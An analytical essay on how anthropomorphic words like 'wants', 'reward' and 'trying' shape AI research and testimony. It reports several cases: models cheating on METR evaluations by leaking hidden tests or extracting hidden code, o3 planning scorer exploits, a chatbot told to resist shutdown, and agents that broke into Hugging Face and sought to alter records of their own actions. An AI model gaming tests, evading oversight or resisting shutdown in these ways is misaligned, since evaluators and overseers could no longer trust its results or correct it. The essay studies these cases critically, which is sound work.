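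Access is also difficult. Engdahl spent his month in a university laboratory, and Data & Society followed a single biologist. Companies that develop the most capable language models have commercial reasons to keep observers out of meetings about unreleased models, where talk of a model's aims would matter most. People who do let an ethnographer in may be more thoughtful about their work than others, as Moss said of his laboratory.

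Observers of machine learning have also published little of researchers' talk verbatim. Jacoby and Gonzales had video of their physicists, so they could check who said "you" and what happened next. Engdahl mostly gives short quotations within his own description, and readers can't tell how many remarks he left out.

That description also uses intentional vocabulary. Engdahl writes that researchers listen, metaphorically, to how a model speaks, and that two programs in a system "cooperate". Moss writes of machine intelligence asking questions and preserving the power of institutions, although he is describing what people do with it. Both are careful writers who could presumably rephrase. But a reader who took their sentences for the researchers' own would attribute to the researchers a way of talking that may have come from the visitor.

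## Whether the wording changes research conclusions

Melanie Mitchell and other critics claim that describing AI systems in mental terms shapes how experts think about them. If they are right, we should expect researchers who say that a model "reasons" or "seeks reward" to ask different questions, choose different methods or reach different findings than researchers who describe the same model differently. Counting words in abstracts and listening in laboratories can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done if they had used other words.

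### Five assumptions about language models

Ibrahim and Cheng counted human-like wording in recent abstracts, but they call the words only the "tip of the iceberg". They are more interested in the underlying assumptions and describe five, one for each stage of a model's development and use.

| Stage | Assumption | An alternative they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Let the model work on a problem in its internal numbers instead of in words |
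| Alignment (making a model safe and helpful) | The model should reason about human values and act on them | Write detailed specifications for each role, and borrow methods from control engineering to keep outputs within bounds |
| Evaluation | Human-like tests measure what models can do | Design tests around the errors that models in particular make |
| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgments and intentions | Treat the behaviour as simulation or role-play |
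| Use | People and models interact as people do with each other | Replace some open conversation with structured inputs and guided steps |

They want researchers to spend more effort on the alternatives without giving up the human comparison, which they credit with several advances.

### Reasoning in words

A model asked for 17 × 24 can write a chain of thought, such as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408." Writing the steps helps because the model's input for each new word includes everything it has already written. Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers' reliance on this method reflects an assumption that reasoning has to happen in language.

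Ibrahim and Cheng's main alternative comes from Hao and colleagues (2025). Before producing each word, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally the model converts this list into a single word, which becomes part of its next input. Hao and colleagues instead feed the list itself back in, so the model can continue without choosing a word at every step. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite a finding that examples made of random text fragments can improve a model's answers as much as a chain of thought does. If so, some of the benefit of written steps may have little to do with reasoning.

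Researchers had other reasons to use written steps, though. The method improved results on difficult problems, and people can read what the model writes. For example, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR searched a model's written reasoning for plans to exploit the scoring of its tests. A safety researcher might prefer written steps even if she believed that hidden states solved problems better. Hao and colleagues also kept the word "reason" in their paper's title, so the word did not stop them from dropping the assumption.

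### Judging outputs by human intentions

Suppose a chatbot working as a shop assistant tells a customer that a lamp is the last one in stock, although its instructions list 40. A researcher who calls this deception may then look for an intention to deceive, and may conclude that the model is deceptive in general. Ibrahim and Cheng warn against both steps. They prefer Murray Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which the model is playing a part, here a pushy salesman. A researcher using this account would examine which texts the model learned from and how later training changed the parts it tends to play.

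They make a similar argument about sycophancy, the usual name for a model's excessive agreement with its users. Because of the name, researchers may treat the problem as a weakness of character and tell the model to be more independent. Other researchers have used the same tendency by having a model mirror users' ideas back to help them clarify their thinking.

These examples show that a description can suggest a next step, but not that it rules out others. A researcher who suspects deception can also examine the training data. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that role-play is a human comparison too. Their argument about "hallucination" is less convincing. They say readers apply the label based on whether an output is useful rather than whether it is correct, but an invented citation is wrong even if someone finds it useful.

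### Whether the words came first

Ibrahim and Cheng's examples show that researchers made some human-like choices in a field full of human-like words. The words may have led to the choices, or researchers may have adopted the methods because they worked and then described them in whatever words seemed natural. The choices and the words may also both have arisen because language models learn from human writing, which makes human methods worth trying and human words easy to apply.

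One of their cases fits the second explanation better than the first. Most language models process text as fragments of words, and Ibrahim and Cheng attribute this to an assumption that divisions that feel natural to people also suit models. But a common way of choosing the fragments comes from a data-compression algorithm, which was designed to save space by merging frequent pairs of characters.

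Their own results also show that wording and method don't always match. Interpretability was among the subfields with the highest share of anthropomorphic abstracts, yet they recommend it as an alternative to training models on human values. To show that vocabulary had caused a choice, they would need a comparison, such as evidence that similar researchers who used fewer of these words tried the alternatives sooner. Theirs is a position paper, and they claim only that the assumptions "may inadvertently constrain" development. Their examples are a good argument for trying neglected methods, whatever the reason those methods were neglected.

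### "Reward" as a number that scales updates

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that many researchers expect trained systems to seek reward, and that the word "reward" makes this seem obvious when it isn't.

His argument is easiest to follow in the arithmetic of policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods. In its simplest form, the rule for changing a parameter θ is

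new θ = θ + step size × reward × slope of ln p

where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. Suppose a cleaning robot has one parameter and puts a can in the bin with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this probability is 0.5. The robot puts the can in the bin, and the slope of ln p is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to 0.73, a reward of 0 would leave it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would lower it to 0.38.

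In this calculation, reward is a number that scales the update. The training procedure uses it after the robot has acted, and the robot never needs to receive it.

Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater", much as McDermott replaced UNDERSTAND with G0034. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it throws away trash. The robot eventually can predict that if it pressed the button, its parameters would change and it would press the button more often. If the button is described as delivering "reward", it seems natural that the robot would want to press it. If the button is described as delivering a number that scales changes to parameters, someone has to explain why a robot whose training strengthened cleaning would want those changes. Turner thinks the robot would be more likely to pursue things that had accompanied reward in training, such as trash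 ending up in the bin. The CoinRun program, which earned its reward for reaching coins, similarly learned to run to the right.

The renaming shows that a step is missing in the inference from "trained with reward" to "seeks reward". Turner also claims that researchers made this inference and weren't just talking loosely. He says he believed it himself while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, and he quotes standard texts.

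The quotations are weaker evidence than Turner's testimony. One text describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises a long-run measure of "reinforcement", so it makes the claim Turner objects to without using the word he blames. The claim may also be correct, because "agent" can mean the learning procedure, which does search for a policy with a high total. Turner's change of mind may not have depended on the word either, since he credits it to conversations with a colleague, Quintin Pope, who challenged his assumptions.

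### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's essay that a sophisticated system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward will tend to outscore one that only tries to complete the task, so training would favour the first. This argument still holds after the renaming. A robot that could predict which rooms a person would score highly might hide some of the mess and receive larger numbers than an honest cleaner, and training might then strengthen the hiding.

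Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward. If the robot earns reward only when trash reaches the bin, a robot that cares about getting trash into the bin does as well as one that cares about reward. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that this argument is weaker when the match with reward is often slightly off, as it is when people score the results and can be fooled. Steven Byrnes agreed with much of the essay but would have said that a system won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

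Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is plainly true of some programs. A program that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction is seeking predicted reward, however researchers describe it.

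Other replies concerned the vocabulary. Richard Ngo thought that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed. Chris van Merwijk said that he and his co-authors had called reward an "objective" in an earlier paper while understanding that it only reinforces computations already in the model. Turner responded that people often told him the point was obvious and then made the mistake anyway. Each relied on his impression of what colleagues believed, but they could have asked those colleagues to predict what particular trained systems would do when getting reward and doing the task required different actions.

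### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, one decision about how to classify a model's behaviour changed a published estimate more than twentyfold. METR (2026) was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got its results using methods the tasks did not allow. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR called this cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

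| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those runs are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

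METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The classification changed the estimate a great deal, but METR's overall conclusion did not depend on it.

The word itself may have had no effect, since METR would have needed a scoring rule even if it had called these runs "type B". But the word could have influenced which rule seemed right, because people expect cheating to be failed, while "found a shortcut" sounds like something that deserves credit. In a test of hacking ability, extracting hidden code might be the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. METR published all three results, so readers could see how much the choice of rule mattered.

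### An aim or a broken rule

Under METR's 2026 definition, a model cheats if it improves its score by exploiting bugs or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The definition doesn't refer to the model's aims. NIST, the US standards institute, took a similar position in late 2025. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no explicit rule and regardless of whether the model understood what the evaluator expected. NIST's reason is that the test may then no longer measure what it was built to measure.

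In 2025, METR had used the looser label "reward hacking", which was hard to apply in two cases. In one task, models often wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems, wrongly assuming that the answers were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models might have learned to do this by exploiting tests in training. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, often getting very high scores. METR left this task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the instructions.

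Taken literally, the 2026 definition reverses both decisions. Looking for answers that don't exist isn't cheating under this definition, because it can't improve a score, but using forbidden operations to raise a score is cheating. The earlier decisions depended partly on why the model acted, whereas the later definition requires only that the model broke a rule or exploited a bug and that this affected the score.

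The later definition is enough for scoring a test, but not for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. A model that forgot an instruction might improve with a reminder, while one that pursues high scores might look for another loophole. In 2025 tests, after OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to exploit a scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. These results are evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but they don't establish that o3 was pursuing reward. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so even the term "reward hacking" refers to behavior they probably learned in training.

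### Two experiments on readers

Some researchers have tested how wording affects members of the public. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Nanna Inie and colleagues invented eight pairs of products, such as two language tutors or two health apps, and described each product once with anthropomorphic language and once without it. The 954 participants saw one product in each pair described with anthropomorphic language and the other without it. They then chose the product they would trust more, the one they thought would give better results, or both.

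On personal trust, participants chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plainer one 2,441 times, or 51% against 49%. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The wording seemed to matter for some products. Participants favoured the anthropomorphic descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they favoured the plainer descriptions of drones. But Inie and colleagues ran many comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance. Participants' comments suggest that they were often thinking about something other than the wording, such as whether an app handled hobbies or money.

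In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. Their 815 participants, all US residents, answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. In the main experiment, the packets were about either language models or recommendation systems, and Hou and colleagues edited each into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

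The researchers compared how much opinions changed after each version, on 13 measures that included responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. For each measure they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor can support the claim that the wording made no difference, which a non-significant result in an ordinary significance test cannot do. With the two technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one and were inconclusive on five.

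Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. However, these articles made different claims, while the main packets differed only in wording. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects, or that small effects could build up over years of reading.

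### An experiment on researchers

Neither study tested the critics' claim about experts. Deciding whether to trust a shopping app is different from choosing which experiment to run next. Researchers might be harder to influence than the public because they know a technical description, or easier because they use the words every day to form hypotheses. Inie and colleagues found no association between participants' preferences and their knowledge of computers, but participants rated their own knowledge, and knowing computers well is not the same as training models. Testing the critics' claim would require giving experts different wordings and comparing the conclusions they draw.

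An experimenter could recruit 600 machine learning researchers and show them all the same videos, code and training results for programs playing an unpublished game similar to CoinRun. A third of them, chosen at random, would read that the program "wants the coin". Another third would read that touching the coin produced a number that scaled the parameter updates. The rest would read only how often the program touched the coin.

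The researchers would then estimate the probability that each program will go for the coin after somebody moves it, and choose two further experiments from a list of ten. The experimenter would already have moved the coins, and so could score the predictions. Only some of the programs should really pursue coins, because otherwise wording that just made everybody more sceptical would seem to make them more accurate.

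If the critics are right, researchers who read "wants" should be too confident about programs that only run to the right, and less likely to choose the experiment that moves the coin. But they might predict better than the other group, as McCarthy would expect if the word helps people think of useful possibilities. With 200 people in each group, if 50% of one group and 35% of the other chose that experiment, the difference would be about three times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance. A difference of 5 percentage points would probably be too small to distinguish from chance.

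An hour of using unfamiliar words may not do much to change a habit formed over ten years. A longer study could give student teams the same reinforcement learning software for a term, with the central quantity named "reward" in half the copies and "update scale" in the others, and compare the experiments they run. A null result would be hard to interpret because the students would still meet the word "reward" in textbooks and conversations, but a clear difference would be strong evidence for the critics.

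## What the vocabulary is evidence for

Most people will never run an experiment on a model, so their beliefs about its aims depend on what others tell them. Philosophers call this evidence testimony. A researcher's remark that a model "wants to please the user" may reach a journalist, an official or a colleague at another laboratory, and each has to decide how much to infer from it.

Some philosophers hold that listeners may trust a speaker by default. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses Tyler Burge's version, in which a listener may accept anything a speaker presents as true if he understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. The researcher's remark may not qualify for this trust. If "wants" is shorthand for a 30-point difference in how often the model agrees with people, she is presenting only that difference as true. A listener who can't tell whether she means more doesn't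 yet understand what he would be accepting.

Alvin Goldman is more concerned with what the listener knows about the speaker. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. A researcher who has only watched a program in mazes with the exit in the top right corner is like the blindfolded man in one respect. She may know a great deal about the program, but she has had no chance to see whether it heads for the exit or for the corner.

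### How far one remark should move a listener

Suppose that 20% of the systems in a laboratory are goal-directed, and that people there use the word "trying" about 90% of the goal-directed systems and 75% of the others. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the word used about a goal-directed system divided by the probability of hearing it used about any other system, which here is 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2.

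To update his belief, a listener multiplies the odds by this ratio. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so after hearing the word he should have odds of

0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30

which is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%. The remark has moved him by three percentage points.

People in a second laboratory say "trying" only of systems that have passed a test, such as finding the exit after somebody moved it. The test is imperfect, so they use the word for 80% of the goal-directed systems and 10% of the others. They are therefore 8 times as likely to use it for a goal-directed system as for another system. When they say a system is "trying", the odds that it is goal-directed rise to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

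| | Goal-directed systems called "trying" | Other systems called "trying" | Share of "trying" systems that are goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 180 of 200 | 600 of 800 | 180 of 780, or 23% |
| Second laboratory | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160 of 240, or 67% |

In the first laboratory, where people describe almost every system as "trying", a listener learns more when they avoid the word than when they use it. They avoid it for 20 goal-directed systems and 200 others, so its absence lowers the probability that a system is goal-directed from 20% to 9%. A researcher there who pointedly describes a system in some other way may have noticed something about it.

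Nobody has measured these percentages for real laboratories. The second is probably high in some places, since engineers have written that a queueing system "must decide" whether to admit a job. A listener can roughly estimate it by asking the speaker which of her systems she would not describe as trying. If she can't think of any, her saying that a system is trying should barely change what he believes about it.

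### Ten people with the same idiom

If ten people in the first laboratory say that a system is trying, multiplying by 1.2 ten times would overstate the evidence. It would give a ratio of about 6.2 and raise the probability from 20% to 61%. Twenty people would raise it to 91%, so a listener could become almost certain just by hearing more people in the same laboratory say it.

The multiplication is valid only if the speakers are independent in a particular sense. Write G for "the system is goal-directed", and A and B for "the first researcher says 'trying'" and "the second researcher says 'trying'". The ratio for both remarks together is

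[ P(A | G) / P(A | not G) ] × [ P(B | A and G) / P(B | A and not G) ]

The second bracket is the probability that the second researcher agrees with the first if the system is goal-directed, divided by the probability that she agrees if it isn't. If she would agree 80% of the time in either case, the bracket equals 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, and her remark adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. His clearest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that learning a thousand of them agree with him gives an outsider no more reason to believe him.

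Zach Barnett, another philosopher, argues that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts as no more evidence than one person's. A visitor to a reinforcement learning group could predict that a new student will be saying "the agent is trying" within a month, without knowing anything about the agents she will train. Bender and Inie observe that people learn patterns of language use from each other. They see this as a reason for hope, since new habits can spread the same way, but it also means that thousands of people may use a phrase that came from a single source.

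David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong if people choose carefully whom to follow. A student might adopt her supervisor's descriptions because she has seen his predictions come true and those of his rivals fail. A listener could then learn something about the supervisor from her agreement, but much less if she had picked up the descriptions in her first week.

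Researchers can also use the same words and still be independent. If one group moves the exit and another blocks the usual corridor, both may say afterwards that the program is trying to get out. Either test could have shown that the other group was wrong.

### When builders are good judges of goals

The people who build a model know more about it than almost anyone, but expertise is specific to a domain, so that knowledge may not be a reason to defer to them about the model's aims. On Goldman's account, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about the questions in a domain and the skill to answer new ones. Knowing slightly more than everyone else isn't enough if everyone else knows almost nothing.

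Some of a builder's knowledge helps in judging what a program wants. The people who trained the CoinRun program knew where the coin had always been during training, so they could work out that the training levels alone wouldn't show what the program was after, and they had reason to be cautious about saying what it wanted. Other skills have little to do with the question. An engineer may be very good at keeping a large model's training stable and never have watched the finished model deal with a customer.

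A track record is better evidence than a job title that a researcher's descriptions can be trusted, and outsiders can often check it. In Goldman's example, only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. It may likewise take an expert to predict that a program will run past the coin, but anyone can watch it do so. A researcher's next description deserves some trust if she has made such predictions for 20 programs and got 18 right, when assuming that each program would behave as it did in training would have got only 11 right.

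Goldman also tells listeners to consider a speaker's interests. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A company that sells "agents" has a reason to describe them as pursuing goals, and a company facing a lawsuit may have a reason to describe the same systems as tools. Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding. This could be true of people who study dangerous goals in AI as well as those who sell the systems, and more testimony from the same community wouldn't correct the exaggeration.

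Deferring to an expert also makes sense only if the expert has drawn an inference. Ward (2017), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, describes experts as authorities when others take the expert's inference as a reason to draw the same inference, without examining the evidence themselves. An engineer who says "it's trying to connect" out of habit hasn't weighed any evidence about goals, so a listener who defers to her is relying on a judgement she never made.

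### "The builders say it wants things, so it does"

This inference treats the first laboratory's 23% as if it were 100%. Even in the second laboratory, a third of the systems that people described as trying were not goal-directed. The speaker may also be right that a program is pursuing something but wrong about what it is pursuing. Anyone who had watched CoinRun only in training could easily have made that mistake.

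People who repeat a claim about wanting often leave out the circumstances. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) checks one such claim, that a chatbot has already shown that it doesn't want to be shut down, against transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. As in the scheming experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, the testers had told the chatbot to achieve a goal at all cost, in this case advancing renewable energy. They then gave it a company email explaining that it was being shut down because the company no longer wanted that goal.

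The instructions are a good reason to reject the idea that the chatbot already wanted to survive. The magazine says that the chatbot "didn't care" and that a human told it to care. This goes a little too far, since a system can pursue an aim that somebody gave it five minutes ago. The transcripts are evidence about where the aim came from, which is a separate question from whether the chatbot's actions depended on it.

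### "The builders speak loosely, so it has no goals"

Suppose engineers say "trying" of every system they build, whether or not it is trying. They then use the word for 100% of the systems that are trying and 100% of those that aren't, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that a system was trying should stay at 20%. The word is no evidence either way, so he has no reason to drop to zero. Similarly, parents often have very little evidence when they say a baby wants its bottle, but they may still be right.

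In the blog post *Anthropic*, Szczesny says that the company, which makes the Claude models, deserves some of the criticism it gets for language such as "model welfare". But he thinks most critics make the mistake of not separating the language from the company's methods and the problems it is working on, and that it would be naive to assume there is no underlying problem. He is right that objections to the language don't rule out a problem, but someone still has to show that one exists.

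The inference is weaker still because the systems have changed. Jessica Hullman, the computer scientist who worries about people slipping from "as if" into projection, recalls that talk of intelligence and learning once seemed harmless because nothing worked very well. She says the labels were "clearly aspirational" then and are much easier to believe now. If engineers adopted a word loosely for programs that barely worked and kept it as the programs improved, that loose use is evidence about the old programs, and the word may or may not fit the new ones better.

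### What the words do support

A linguist who hears forty researchers say "the agent is trying" has forty observations of how the field talks, even if they learned the phrase from each other, because she is studying how the phrase spreads. The same remarks may be little more than one piece of evidence about the agent's aims, since the researchers may be repeating a phrase rather than judging the agent independently.

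The words are also evidence about which descriptions practitioners find useful, although a phrase can survive because it is short or funny. The evidence is stronger when people return to a phrase after working to replace it. If a team spends a month trying to describe its program by listing rules, gives up, and goes back to saying that the program wants to finish early, that description is probably useful to them. How it helps them is harder to say, since Gilbert and Mulkay found that scientists' descriptions varied with their purposes.

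A practitioner's choice of words can also point to behaviour worth testing. She may have watched thousands of runs, and the object of her verb can be informative even when the verb is not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who have seen a program in varied levels say "it wants to go right" of 60% of the programs that run right regardless of the coin, and of 5% of the programs that follow the coin. The remark is then 12 times as likely for a program that runs right regardless. She might have said "wants" of either kind of program, but she would probably not have said "right" of one that follows the coin. Moving the coin would test which kind it is.

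### "Seemed primarily motivated"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answer keys. The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety research organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

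This wording is more careful than shop talk. It includes "seemed" and "primarily", as well as the rival aim, so a reader knows what would make it false. Elsewhere they are less guarded, writing that agents were "very interested in" altering the record of their own actions, and that agents who discovered a shared message board "often expressed great excitement". Their example is a line of written reasoning that begins "OH MY GOD!", which is good evidence that a model produced an exclamation but does not by itself show that the model was excited.

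The record behind the report consists mainly of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. No one could read all this in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the analysis. It looked at the 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour for joining, and tagged the motives they expressed, sometimes several per agent. It tagged 97 agents for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 for helping peers.

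GPT-5.6 Sol also tagged each agent with a main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say that it was often unclear which of the two applied, and that they had no time to inspect the tags in detail. If about 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two groups would be the same size.

Some other evidence supports "primarily". The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. An agent that only needed the answers would have had little reason to keep looking. This argument doesn't depend on the tags, although the investigators learned what the agents "believed" from the same messages and reasoning.

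Some of the psychological words came from the agents themselves, who wrote of the "collective" and of "sacrifice" when an agent risked failing its own task to get information for others. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. In one case they quote, an agent reasons that it should keep its promise to run a risky experiment. They say in a footnote that their analysis didn't make clear whether the agent ever ran the experiment.

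Other people soon repeated the language. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, on the agents' "rational sacrifice", and David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, on "a complex mini-society of AIs". By September, Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) was explaining the term "anthropomorphism". Hall and Rein are knowledgeable, but in these remarks they were responding to the investigators' findings. On Goldman's account, their remarks add evidence only if they would have been less likely to make them had the findings been wrong. Without the transcripts, it would have been hard for them to detect such an error.

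According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigators to ask whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation. The investigators also couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test how it behaved in other circumstances.

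Their wording therefore supports the claim that what the agents wrote and did during one week in July fits an interest in the scorer better than an interest in the answers. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers give new agents, in a properly isolated test, a full and accurate description of how the scorer works. The description should make agents look for ways out less often if they do so to learn about the scorer, and should make less difference if they are after the answers. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so the experiment would have to use another model, and the result might not apply to the one that led the attack.

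### Comparing the words with scores

Researchers could replace the invented percentages with real ones if they had many systems, a record of how the people who work with each system describe it, and a separate measurement of how goal-directed each system is.

Researchers should collect practitioners' descriptions before the systems are scored, since seeing a high score may lead a practitioner to start saying "wants". Observers could note unprompted remarks at work, then ask each speaker what the system would do if its circumstances changed. Other people would label the remarks without knowing which system each one refers to. A second team would score the systems without seeing the descriptions.

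People may say "wants" of anything that talks, so the collection should include fluent chatbots with low scores and silent controllers with high ones. The speakers should come from many laboratories, since fifty people from one group might reflect little more than that group's habit. With 50 goal-directed systems and 50 others, a difference between 90% and 75% would be only about twice its standard error, and with 200 of each it would be about four times. A difference between 80% and 10% would be obvious in a much smaller study.

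Several measures could supply the scores, but they should record more than success. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong objective can still appear competent and helpful. One candidate is MEG, from MacDermott and colleagues. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes another, from Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who calculated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". Practitioners answer a similar question when they choose their words, but Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

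A search of arXiv found no study that makes this comparison to test whether practitioners' descriptions correspond to anything in the systems, though a single search could have missed one, especially in a sociology journal. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes close, but it tests how people respond to a description. Its participants judged how far an AI system caused the outcome in scenarios that gave the system different amounts of agency.

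Rajcic and Søgaard would object to the scores. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and measures of a model's internal states depend on what those states mean. The researchers could respond by using several measures built on different assumptions. If the measures ranked the systems in much the same order and practitioners' word choices matched that order, the objection would be much weaker. If the measures disagreed, the researchers could still find out which measure, if any, matches practitioners' use of "trying", and so what a listener can infer from the word.
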